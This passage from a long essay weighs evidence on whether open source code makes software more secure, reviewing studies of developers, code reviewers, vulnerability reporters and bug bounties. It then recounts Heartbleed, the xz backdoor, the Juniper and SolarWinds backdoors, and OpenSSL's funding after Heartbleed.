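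In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late project makes it later, because they need training and have to coordinate with everyone else. Poor coordination could also lead newcomers to introduce vulnerabilities.

Raymond's main evidence was that Linux had few bugs and ran for months or even years without stopping. This is weak evidence of security, because users don't normally run into a program's vulnerabilities by accident, as *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, 2021) points out. To test the many-eyes claim for vulnerabilities, researchers have studied authors, users, reviewers and outside reporters separately.

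### More authors

For *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), Meneely worked with Laurie Williams at North Carolina State University and counted how many people had changed each file in three open-source projects during the 16 to 24 months before a release. He then recorded which files were found to have a vulnerability in the years after the release.

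| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 557 | 84 | 19 |
| Files they changed | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Files with a later vulnerability | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Average developers per vulnerable file | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average developers per other file | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average changes per vulnerable file | 14.2 | 18 | 13 |
| Average changes per other file | 4.0 | 2 | 4 |

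In all three projects, vulnerable files had at least twice as many developers as other files. Among kernel files that nine or more people had changed, 44.4% had a later vulnerability, compared with 2.9% of other kernel files.

But there were very few such files. They accounted for only 9.5% of the 284 vulnerable files, or about 27. If those 27 made up 44.4% of the group, the group contained about 61 files. The other 257 vulnerable files were among almost 10,400 files with fewer developers. That is 2.5%, so the published percentages do not fit together exactly.

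The pattern also holds at a lower threshold, so it is not limited to a few extreme cases. Of the files with four or more developers, 11.2% were vulnerable (about 150 of 1,340), compared with about 1.5% of files with three or fewer. Those roughly 150 files made up 53% of all vulnerable files.

None of this shows that extra developers cause vulnerabilities. Developers had changed the vulnerable kernel files more than three times as often as the other files, and every change is a chance to make a mistake. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of adding a vulnerability, whoever makes it. A file with four changes then has about a 4% chance of containing one, and a file with 14 changes has about a 13% chance. The file with 14 changes will probably also have had more developers, even though the number of developers doesn't affect the risk in this example.

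Meneely's figures cannot separate these explanations. Of the kernel files with 33 or more changes, 36.0% were vulnerable, and these made up 8.4% of all the vulnerable files. The results for files with nine or more developers were similar. In PHP, the threshold of 33 changes identified vulnerable files better than the threshold of nine developers.

Large files also have more room for mistakes and give more people a reason to edit them. Central files, such as those that manage memory or network traffic, may attract both more developers and more people looking for flaws. Meneely counted developers before the release and vulnerabilities after it, so the people who came to repair those vulnerabilities could not have inflated the developer count.

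He also found that files were more likely to be vulnerable if they had been worked on by groups that otherwise had little contact, or by people who were also changing many other files. He took the result about separate groups as support for Raymond's view that people should work on code together. A model that combined all four of his measures flagged 5.3% of the kernel files, which included only 31.6% of the vulnerable ones.

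Two later studies did not rely on reported vulnerabilities. In *Linus's Law*, Favato, Ishitani and colleagues (2019) used static analysers, which search every file equally thoroughly, however popular it is. In seven Java projects, they found more flaws in files with more developers. In nearly 100 Python projects, they found no relationship between flaws and the number of forks (copies that other people make to work on), which they used as a rough measure of the number of developers. Equal searching makes extra attention a less likely explanation for the Java result, but busier files could still have both more developers and more flaws.

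Amit and Feitelson (2020), in *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric*, examined 7,557 active GitHub projects. They estimated what share of each project's changes were bug fixes, using developers' descriptions of the changes. Projects with fewer developers had a lower share, which Amit and Feitelson interpreted as higher quality.

All these studies count people who write code, and those people introduce mistakes as well as notice other people's. The studies are evidence against the idea that a large team makes code secure, but they do not test whether having more people read the code helps.

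### More users

Amit and Feitelson also reported evidence for Linus's law. They compared popular and less popular projects within the same organisation, counting a project as popular if it was in the top 5% by GitHub stars, which users award to projects that interest them. The popular projects had a higher share of bug fixes. An organisation probably holds all its projects to similar standards, so the difference suggests that a larger audience found more of the bugs.

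This interpretation is plausible, but it treats a high share of bug fixes as a sign of good detection, while the comparison of team sizes treats it as a sign of poor quality. The measure cannot distinguish between the two. An organisation's popular projects may also be more complicated or change faster, which would give them more bugs to fix. The data also cover bugs of every kind, not just vulnerabilities.

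Still, the result agrees with Brooks's remark, quoted by Raymond, that more users find more bugs. It also fits Ruohonen and Ramadan's finding that PHP packages with reported vulnerabilities had more users on average. Neither study shows how many flaws remain. Many people can depend on code that hardly anyone examines, as the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL showed in 2014.

### More reviewers

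In code review, other developers read a proposed change before it becomes part of the program and can ask its author to correct it. Many open-source projects and companies require code review for every change.

In 2014, Meneely and other researchers published a study of 159,254 reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Google's Chromium browser. Files with more reviewers were more likely to have a vulnerability discovered after release, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of security fixes, and more likely if the reviewers were unfamiliar with their collaborators.

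*Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) notes that the result for reviewer numbers might reflect bystander apathy, where each person relies on someone else to look carefully. But developers may also ask more people to review code they already know is risky, so the extra reviewers may not be causing the vulnerabilities. Adjusting for file size removes only part of this problem, since short files can also contain difficult code.

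Thompson compared 2,881 GitHub projects. Their public issue trackers held 464,280 entries, too many to read, so he trained a neural network to estimate how many concerned security. In tests covering a wide range of security shares, its estimates of the share were off by four percentage points on average. That error is large when only about 4.5% of entries concern security, although random errors should partly cancel out over thousands of projects.

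He counted a change as unreviewed if its author added it to the program without anyone else commenting. Ten more unreviewed changes were associated with 3.0% more issues in total and 1.7% more security issues. The typical number of people commenting on a change had no significant relationship with either. Projects with more comments on specific lines of code had fewer issues in total, but not significantly fewer security issues. So it seemed to matter whether anyone reviewed a change, but not how many people did.

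Thompson then looked at 102 projects that had started reviewing more of their changes partway through their history. On average, the share of changes that received some review rose from 13% to 63%. He compared these projects with 1,576 others where review remained rare. The table shows how many security issues his model predicted for the later period, depending on how many a project had in the earlier one.

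| Security issues before | Later issues, review still rare | Later issues, more review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| 50 | 33.7 | 21.1 |

More review was associated with fewer security issues only in projects that already had many. The model predicts fewer reported issues after a project takes up review only if the project had more than about 29 before. Projects that took up review had an average of 14, so the model predicts an increase for a typical one.

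This does not necessarily mean that review made the software worse. Thompson suspected that some of the comparison projects had become less active, which would reduce their issue counts. Projects may also adopt review because they are growing and attracting more reports. He found no significant effect on security issues in another 42 projects where review had reached about 80% of changes, but this group was small. The study gives some support for introducing review in projects with a poor security record, but the effect of review on other projects remains unclear.

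### Which flaws reviewers catch

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, avoided part of the problem with risky code by studying only changes that contained a security flaw. From 404,878 reviews in Google's open-source Chromium OS, they identified 516 in which a reviewer caught the flaw and 374 in which the reviewers approved the flawed change. This let them examine how the successful reviews differed from the unsuccessful ones.

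The number of reviewers made no significant difference. The strongest predictor was the number of directories, or folders of code, that a change affected, and reviewers missed more flaws when there were more of them. They did better when the review took longer, when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work, and when the reviewer had done a larger share of the file's past reviews. But people who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss a flaw, which surprised Paul and colleagues. The busiest reviewers may receive the hardest changes or have less time for each one.

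The type of flaw also mattered a great deal.

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to close or release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parts running at once | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as of a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Weak access control | 8 | 58 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
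| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to verify that data are authentic | 0 | 13 |

Reviewers tended to catch mistakes visible in a few lines and miss those they could recognise only by running the program or understanding distant parts of it. For example, to see that a program uses memory after releasing it, a reviewer may have to follow that memory through several files, while the review tool highlights only the lines that changed.

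These numbers are not detection rates, because Paul and colleagues collected the two groups in different ways. They found successful reviews by searching comments for 105 words, including "race", "overflow" and the names of several dangerous functions, which probably made some types of flaw easier to count than others. They took the missed flaws from the project's bug tracker, which contains only those that somebody eventually found. Still, the gap between 53 to 0 and 3 to 62 is so wide that the search method probably doesn't explain all of it.

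Experiments can remove more of these problems by giving every reviewer the same code. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and those with more experience were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report code as vulnerable.

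The experiment supports using more than one reviewer, since even the best one missed something. It also suggests that years of experience are a poor way to choose reviewers. This is consistent with the Chromium study, where the experience that helped was in fixing vulnerabilities in Chromium itself.

Reviewers may also miss a flaw they can recognise. Braz and colleagues asked developers to review code containing a common type of vulnerability. Many of those who missed it found it once the researchers told them it was there. Reviewers have many other things to check, such as whether the change works and whether others can understand it. Adding another reviewer with the same priorities may not help much.

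### More outside reporters

People outside a project can also look for and report flaws in finished software. Alexopoulos and colleagues identified 2,193 people and organisations that had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's products, the Apache web server, PHP and the Linux kernel.

They found that about 20% of the reporters had made about 80% of the reports. This can only be a rough description of the combined data, because the other 1,754 reporters must have made at least one report each. That would be 37% of 4,756, rather than 20%, unless many vulnerabilities had several reporters. But the distribution was clearly uneven, with a few very productive reporters and many who reported only one or two flaws.

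First-time and productive reporters both mattered. First-time reporters made a significant share of each year's reports in all four projects, and years with more reporters also had more reports. Productive reporters specialised in particular projects and types of flaw. The most productive reporters at Mozilla stayed involved for a median of more than eight years, much longer than those in the other projects.

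Most reporters did not work for the organisation behind the project, and only 35% had contributed code to it. About half of all reports came from people who named an employer or other affiliation, so many of these outsiders were probably not hobbyists. Some reports led to a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw, but these were a minority in every project.

Bounty programmes provide more direct evidence on the value of additional searchers. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 programmes on HackerOne, a website that connects organisations with people who look for flaws in their systems. The number of bugs found in a programme was proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.10. There was no sign of diminishing returns, since a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.14 times as many bugs.

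Maillart and colleagues' data probably exaggerate the benefit of recruiting more researchers. The data come from records of rewards, which leave out people who searched and found nothing. Everyone in the records found at least one bug, so more people almost automatically means more bugs. Programmes with many easily found flaws may also attract more researchers, in which case the flaws would explain the number of researchers.

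Within one programme, the frequency of an individual researcher's kth discovery fell in proportion to k^−1.85, so tenth discoveries were about 28% as common as fifth ones. Total rewards grew with the number of discoveries, but not fast enough to make up for the falling odds of further discoveries, so researchers did better by moving to another programme.

Maillart and colleagues explained this with a theory from Brady, Anderson and Ball, whose work also underlies Anderson's theorem. In this theory, each person's skills and habits expose certain flaws. After finding those, the person makes slow progress, while a newcomer with different habits can find others. Maillart and colleagues therefore advised programmes to focus more on recruiting new people than on keeping their best performers. They criticised Uber for using its programme to select researchers to hire, since this could discourage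 everyone who did not expect a job.

Reviewers' attention is also limited. Weekly discoveries fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the number of weeks since a programme's launch, so the tenth week produced about 40% as many as the first. For each new programme that opened in a given month, existing programmes each received about one fewer report that month. Some of the reviewers a project gains therefore come from other projects, and a small project without money or prestige may attract very few.

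### Why numbers help some searches more than others

The evidence on reporters supports the many-eyes claim more than the evidence on reviewers does, but an example shows how both can be right. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing a badly calculated buffer size, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten reviewers working independently will notice it. But if only one developer in 100 understands a program's login system well enough to notice a flaw in it, ten developers chosen at random have less than a 10% chance of including such a person, while maintainers who know whom to ask need only one reviewer.

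Outside reporters are self-selected. Raymond thought open projects benefited because contributors choose their own work, so those who take part are likely to be interested and capable. If a program has thousands of potential readers, one of them may already know about login systems and decide to examine the program's, even if the project doesn't know that person exists. By contrast, most reviews involve a few colleagues who often have similar knowledge, so another colleague may add little new.

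Contributors who choose their own tasks leave gaps where the work is difficult or dull. The World Bank, citing the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson, reports that open projects seem better at finding simple bugs and misuse. Experienced, paid auditors or bounty programmes are more likely to find flaws that require a deep understanding of the program.

A project that wants fewer vulnerabilities should therefore make sure that someone reviews every change, keep changes small, and send risky ones to people who have fixed flaws in that code before. It should also tell reviewers to look for security problems and keep attracting new outsiders to search for flaws. A company can do all of this without publishing its source code. Uber, for example, pays outsiders to look for flaws in its service. But a company that keeps its code private gives up the chance that a stranger with the right knowledge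 will read it.

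## Heartbleed, the xz backdoor and hidden code in proprietary products

People on both sides of the debate regularly cite four security failures. Two were in open-source software: Heartbleed, an accidental flaw in OpenSSL, and a backdoor that an attacker hid in the compression software xz. The other two were backdoors in closed-source products from Juniper Networks and SolarWinds. Investigators have documented all four well enough to check who found the problem, how long it took and whether access to the source code helped.

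### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts connections for web servers, email and many other services. Its Heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the one at the other end of a connection is still responding. The first computer sends a short message along with the message's length, and the second sends the same message back.

The vulnerable versions of OpenSSL did not check that a request's stated length matched its real length. If an attacker sent the five-letter message "hello" but gave its length as 20,000 bytes, the server would send back those five bytes followed by the next 19,995 bytes of its own memory. The extra bytes could include passwords or the private key that proves the website's identity. An attacker could get up to about 65,000 bytes with each request. The patch made OpenSSL discard any request whose stated length is greater than its real length.

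*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, traces the flaw's history and measures its effects. OpenSSL's developers added the Heartbeat code on 31 December 2011 and released it in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, after it had been in public code for more than two years, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently 12 days later, on 2 April. Ozment had found the same kind of rediscovery in Microsoft's bulletins.

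Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from four networks and found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before OpenSSL announced it on 7 April. The recordings covered only certain periods and would mainly have revealed widespread scanning, so they cannot rule out a few careful attacks.

Most secure websites depended on OpenSSL, but its developers had few resources. Durumeric and colleagues wrote that the library received "negligible support" and thought a code review would probably have caught Heartbleed. That is plausible for such a simple mistake, although missing input checks were among the flaws reviewers most often overlooked in Paul and colleagues' study of Chromium OS.

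Heartbleed is strong evidence against the idea that publishing code is enough to get it examined. It had been in the code for about 2.3 years, well below the 7.1-year average for OpenSSL flaws in Alexopoulos and colleagues' data. It became famous because it was easy to exploit and affected so many sites.

Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable. The range is wide because many owners had installed the patch before the first large scan, two days after the announcement. In that scan, 60% of the encrypted sites supported Heartbeat, and 91% of those ran web server software known to be affected, which gives the upper figure of 55%. The lower figure counts only sites that had already been using other features introduced in the same version of OpenSSL.

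The largest sites fixed Heartbleed quickly. At least 44 of the 100 most popular had been vulnerable, but only five still were 22 hours after the announcement, and none were after 48 hours. Of the encrypted sites in the top million, 11% were still vulnerable after two days and 3% after almost two months. The first attack the researchers recorded came about 21 and a half hours after the announcement.

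Installing the patch did not help if an attacker had already copied the site's private key. Only 10% of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates (the files browsers use to check that a key belongs to a site) within the next month. Of those that did, 14% kept the same key, so the new certificate did not protect them.

Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, researchers emailed a random half of the people responsible for computers that were still vulnerable, and waited before emailing the rest. Eight days later, 39.5% of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the second group, who had not yet been emailed. Most of the operators who answered a follow-up survey had known about Heartbleed but had missed some of their machines or did not control them.

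Many closed products were also vulnerable because they contained OpenSSL. The researchers identified 74 types of affected devices and software packages, including firewalls, printers and security cameras. Such devices made up 56% of the vulnerable computers in one scan, and their owners often had no way to install a fix. The closed code around OpenSSL did not protect these owners and left them dependent on the manufacturer for a repair.

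### How an attacker took over xz

Unlike Heartbleed, which was an unnoticed mistake, the xz backdoor was a deliberate attack by someone who had become one of the project's maintainers. xz Utils compresses files and is a standard part of many Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, mostly alone and without pay.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code changes. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. More useful patches followed. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over to a new maintainer. Collin replied that health problems had limited what he could do and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". He added that Tan might take on a bigger role.

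Many of the email addresses used to apply the pressure appeared nowhere else on the internet, so they were probably fakes created to help Tan. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time. That month Tan also arranged to be notified when Google's automated testing service found bugs in xz.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified Tan's work over the two years and five months. Most of it was documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny. Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions and created the GitHub organisation that held the project's new repository. Only eight of Tan's commits, or recorded changes to the code, were malicious, all of them from 2024. Przymus and Durieux concluded that Tan would have been very hard to distinguish from an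 enthusiastic volunteer at the time.

Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora compile much of their software from release packages that each project prepares. These packages often contain automatically generated files that are not in the public repository, so a difference between the two is not suspicious in itself. Tan hid most of the backdoor in the repository, among test files whose contents nobody expected to be readable. The code that activated it was only in the packages for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, so even a careful reader of the public repository could not have seen the whole attack. Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirmed in *xz backdoor* that the hidden files were harmless without the activating code.

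The target was OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use xz, but several distributions had modified it so that it also loaded part of xz. On those systems, an attacker with a particular private key could have run commands without logging in. If the new versions of xz had reached the distributions' finished releases, the attacker could have broken into a very large number of servers.

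Open development threatened the attack but also helped the attacker. On 29 February 2024, a developer publicly proposed a change to another Linux component that would have broken the link between OpenSSH and xz. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker sped up because they saw this change coming. On 4 March, a memory-checking tool began to report errors in the new version of xz. Tan gave a false explanation for the errors and on 9 March released version 5.6.1, which removed them. Tan and at least one apparent accomplice then pressed distributions to adopt the new release.

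### The slow logins that exposed the backdoor

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also knew of the memory errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) wrote that he first suspected Debian's copy of xz but then found the backdoor in the project's own releases. He warned the distributions privately on 28 March and told the public the next day.

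The first backdoored version had been available for 33 days. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable releases that most servers run. Przymus and Durieux knew of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

Within days, outsiders extracted the hidden code, compared the packages with the repository and published accounts of Tan's behaviour since 2021. Collin reviewed almost three years of changes and released a clean version on 29 May. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who interacted with the project after the discovery, compared with 19 active developers during the final stage of the attack. A long-standing contributor became the second maintainer. OpenSSL also received much more help after Heartbleed than before.

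### Unauthorised code in Juniper's ScreenOS

Juniper's NetScreen devices protected company and government networks and encrypted traffic between offices. They ran ScreenOS, a closed-source operating system. On 17 December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. That code contained two backdoors. One was a fixed password that gave anyone who knew it full control of a device, and the other let an intruder decrypt private traffic.

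Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, worked out how the second one operated. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. ScreenOS produced them with Dual EC, an algorithm designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which relies on a fixed number that need not be secret. Whoever chooses this number can also create a matching secret number and use it, with a short sample of the algorithm's output, to predict the output that follows.

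The intruder replaced Juniper's fixed number with another and presumably kept the matching secret. Whenever ScreenOS set up an encrypted connection, it revealed enough output to leave someone who had the secret only 65,536 possibilities to try, which a computer can do quickly. The output looked random to everyone else, so testing a device from the outside could not have revealed the change.

The altered number first appeared in an August 2012 release, so it went undetected for about three years and four months. Checkoway and colleagues found that the password was in the code by April 2013, while Bloomberg reported in 2021 that intruders had added the second backdoor in 2014. Bloomberg attributed both to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation.

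Researchers around the world began examining the compiled software immediately after Juniper's announcement and soon identified the password. Checkoway and colleagues then compared dozens of ScreenOS versions released over almost a decade. In 2013, Juniper had assured customers that ScreenOS ran Dual EC's output through a second generator before using it. The researchers showed that a programming error had kept the second generator from ever running in the default configuration. Anyone who knew the secret that matched Juniper's original number could therefore have decrypted traffic since 2008.

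The laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed this error. Several experienced researchers also missed it until Willem Pinckaers spotted it, even though they knew the routine probably contained a bug. Juniper's first patch only restored the company's original number. Juniper promised to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the outsiders' findings.

These researchers learned a great deal without the source code, but not who had made the changes or why Juniper had adopted Dual EC. The answers may be in Juniper's change history and internal emails, which it has not released. An open project's history would at least have shown the date of each change and the account that made it.

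Hiding the source was probably not the main reason the backdoors lasted so long. From 2012 onwards, anyone with two versions of ScreenOS could have compared them, but nobody is known to have done so until Juniper disclosed the backdoors. Juniper's own staff had the source code and still took more than three years to find the changes.

### SolarWinds and the compromised build system

SolarWinds sold Orion, a closed-source program for managing computer networks. Attackers broke into the system that compiled it and made a test run in October 2019. In February 2020, they began inserting a backdoor into the versions that customers received. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the attackers' software waited for the compilation to start, then swapped one source file for a malicious copy. It also included safeguards to keep the compilation from failing, because a failure might have alerted SolarWinds'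 developers.

SolarWinds found that the attackers had put the malicious code only into the compiled product. Reading the stored source code would therefore not have revealed the backdoor, either to the company's own programmers or to outsiders if the code had been published.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company that used Orion, came close to exposing the attack. On 5 October 2020, its monitoring software blocked a malicious download on its Orion server. The company isolated the server, investigated and told SolarWinds, but thought it was a single incident. Rapid7 (2021) credits the security firm FireEye with discovering the wider attack in December. SolarWinds disclosed it on 13 December, 69 days after Palo Alto Networks blocked the download and almost ten months after the attackers began inserting the backdoor.

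### What access to the source code contributed

| Case | Source code | Approximate time undetected | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Open | 2 years | Google and Codenomicon, independently |
| xz backdoor | Open | 33 days | A developer outside the project |
| ScreenOS decryption backdoor | Closed | 3 years 4 months | Juniper's code review |
| ScreenOS password | Closed | 2 years 8 months | Juniper's code review |
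| SolarWinds backdoor | Closed | 10 months | FireEye |

The times run from the first affected release to discovery, except for the SolarWinds figure, which starts when the attackers began inserting the backdoor. The ScreenOS password figure uses Checkoway and colleagues' date.

The backdoors in closed products lasted much longer than the one in xz or those in other open-source projects. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes three other open-source cases. In 2010 and 2011, attackers replaced the official release packages of two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, with backdoored versions that stayed available for several days. In 2021, intruders added a backdoor to PHP's public repository, but developers found it before any release included it. The 2003 attempt to add a backdoor to the Linux kernel also failed.

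The difference in detection times could reflect the attackers as much as the software. The vsFTPd backdoor, which opened when someone typed a smiley in the username, was far cruder than changing one number in an encryption algorithm. Skilled attackers with plenty of time may prefer the closed products that governments and large companies buy.

Freund and Palo Alto Networks are more closely comparable, because both were outsiders who noticed software behaving strangely. Freund could download xz's packages, compare them with the repository and read the public messages in which Tan had explained away the errors. He traced the problem to the project without anyone's permission. Palo Alto Networks reported its incident to SolarWinds, which alone had access to the build system. Only an analysis of one of SolarWinds' own servers showed how the backdoor had got in.

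But Freund noticed the backdoor by measuring a running program, which he could also have done with a closed one, so source access did not help him notice it. He wrote that most of his analysis also came from observing the program as it ran. Openness helped him and others establish where the backdoor came from and what else needed checking. FireEye discovered the SolarWinds attack without that advantage, but more than two months after Palo Alto Networks had seen part of it.

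xz and SolarWinds also had a weakness in common, because in both cases the software that users received did not match the source code. Outsiders can check for this only if they have the source. They can compile it themselves and compare the result with the official version, provided that the same source always produces the same program. For xz, they would also have had to start from the repository rather than the tampered package. The distribution Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day Freund warned the other distributions.

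### Two readings of xz

People who see xz as a failure of openness point out that most of the backdoor was in a public repository, where nobody recognised it. The project's openness to volunteers gave a stranger a way in, and the only long-standing maintainer was too overworked to check everything. The discovery depended on a half-second delay that the attacker might have avoided with better code. Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, said we had been extremely lucky. He believed there had been other attempts to put backdoors into critical software, open or closed, and that some had probably succeeded.

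Supporters of openness reply that an outsider found the backdoor within five weeks, before it reached most users. Others could check his findings immediately, and Collin could not have hidden the problem even if he had wanted to. The attacker spent more than two years doing useful work to gain trust and kept the activating code out of the repository, presumably because someone might have noticed it there. In this view, it was luck that this particular outsider found the backdoor when he did, but someone was likely to find it because many users test early versions.

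Both accounts fit the facts, but they differ on what would have happened if Freund had not noticed the delay. Other people had already run into crashes and memory errors, so someone else might have found the backdoor. But Tan had successfully explained away the memory errors, and Red Hat was due to release its next version of Enterprise Linux about a month after Freund's discovery. The xz case cannot show whether anyone else would have found the backdoor before that release.

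A project can also address at least two causes of the failure without closing its source. It can publish its code without accepting changes from strangers, as Hoepman and Jacobs noted, and it can pay or recruit a second maintainer. Closed-source companies have a similar problem, since they have to decide which employees and contractors to trust. Participants in a US government meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) said that users of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, while users of open source rely on the code and the process that produced it. The participants wanted to know who had helped make the software in both cases.

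### Planting flaws to measure detection

Cases like these cannot show whether backdoors are more common in open or closed software, because nobody knows how many remain hidden. If attackers planted ten backdoors in open programs and ten in closed ones, and defenders found eight of those in open programs but only two of those in closed ones, the public record would contain four times as many open-source backdoors. Unannounced fixes in closed products would widen that gap. Average times to discovery also leave out the backdoors that remain hidden.

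In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota ran an experiment on the Linux kernel using flaws they created themselves, so they knew how many there were. Using false names, they sent the kernel's developers a handful of small patches that seemed to fix minor bugs but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities. They said they warned the reviewers before any flawed patch could enter the kernel, and they concluded that an attacker could get such patches accepted.

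Kernel developers objected that the researchers had experimented on them without their consent and wasted their time. The researchers replied that their university's ethics board had exempted the work from its rules on human research. In April 2021, after another member of the group submitted a series of poor patches, Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university. The group said these patches came from a separate project and were not deliberate attacks. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Kernel developers rechecked hundreds of the university's earlier contributions and found most of them sound.

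The two sides also disagreed about the result. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board concluded that reviewers had rejected or ignored all the patches that were actually flawed, so the review process had worked. Even if that is right, the test was too small to show that review is reliable. If reviewers let through 45% of flawed patches, they would still stop five in a row about 5% of the time.

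A better test would need many more patches and a way to get reviewers' consent without putting them on alert. Alerted reviewers might perform better, as they did in Braz and colleagues' experiment. A project's leaders could approve a test in advance and block the planted flaws themselves, while the reviewers agreed to occasional tests without knowing when they would happen. Closed companies could run the same test on their own staff, but no comparable results from them are available.

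Automated tools are easier to test. Kokkonis and colleagues built one called Lily, which runs the old and new versions of a program for ten minutes on many different inputs. It raises an alarm if the new version interacts with the operating system in a way that is new and unusual for that program. Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of its runs on 13 backdoored commits and 83% of its runs on 50 backdoored releases. It raised false alarms on 0.2% of harmless commits and 4.3% of harmless releases.

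Even these low error rates could burden maintainers, because backdoors are so rare. If one commit in 10,000 contained a backdoor, Lily would raise about 22 false alarms for every backdoor it caught. The researchers concluded that Lily would probably have stopped the PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd attacks, but they did not include xz.

AI models may be able to detect some backdoors without the source code. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 summarised the differences between compiled copies of xz from before and after the attack, then correctly judged the new version malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged the new version harmless when it relied on its own summary, but recognised the danger when given GPT-5's summary. The attack was famous, so the models may have learned about it in training. If the method also works on unfamiliar backdoors, customers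 could use it to check each update to a closed product such as Orion or ScreenOS before installing it.

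## Paid audits compared with volunteer scrutiny

Volunteers choose what to examine and when to stop. In an audit, someone pays specialists to search particular code for a fixed time, even if it is dull. Funders can also pay a project's maintainers to fix flaws that other people find. The effects of funding are best documented for OpenSSL, which companies began to fund after the Heartbleed bug showed how few people maintained it.

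### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

In April 2014, OpenSSL had two main developers, neither full-time, and a backlog of almost 1,500 reported issues. It received about $2,000 a year in donations. The Linux Foundation then set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which large technology companies paid for work on open-source software that the internet relies on. The initiative funded two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By December, the team had fifteen members.

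*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) used OpenSSL's public records to compare the project before and after Heartbleed.

| | Before 2014 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 64 | 91 | 22 |
| Vulnerabilities per year | 4.0 | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| Average severity (out of 10) | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

OpenSSL's published vulnerabilities rose sharply just as the project started to get help. Walden still concluded that it had become more secure, because only five of the 91 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The others were old flaws that people had overlooked. This doesn't prove that the new code was much safer, since most of the code was still old and people had had less time to find flaws in the new code.

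From 2017 to 2019, people reported about as many vulnerabilities per year as in the four years before Heartbleed (7.3 against 7.0), but the later ones were less severe on average. People were probably searching much harder by then, so the similar number suggests that fewer flaws remained.

The larger team also did work that the old one had neglected. It removed outdated code, including support for insecure protocols, which made the program about 11% smaller. From July 2014, a core team member had to approve every change. The number of automated tests eventually grew from 42 to 152.

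Funding did not drive volunteers away. The number of people contributing each month rose from about 7 to 21, and the number of changes from about 46 to 169. But 60% of the people who contributed after Heartbleed made only one change, so the project still relied on a small group for ongoing work.

OpenSSL's use of Coverity's free scanner shows that a free tool does little good unless someone has time to act on its results. Between 2006 and January 2009, the project's developers recorded fixes for bugs the scanner had found. Coverity does not appear in their records again until May 2014, a month after Heartbleed was disclosed.

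Walden could not separate the effects of the funding and the publicity. The publicity from Heartbleed would have attracted researchers to OpenSSL even without the funding. The funding more clearly explains why the project could respond to their reports and reorganise its code at the same time.

### Short audits and continuous testing

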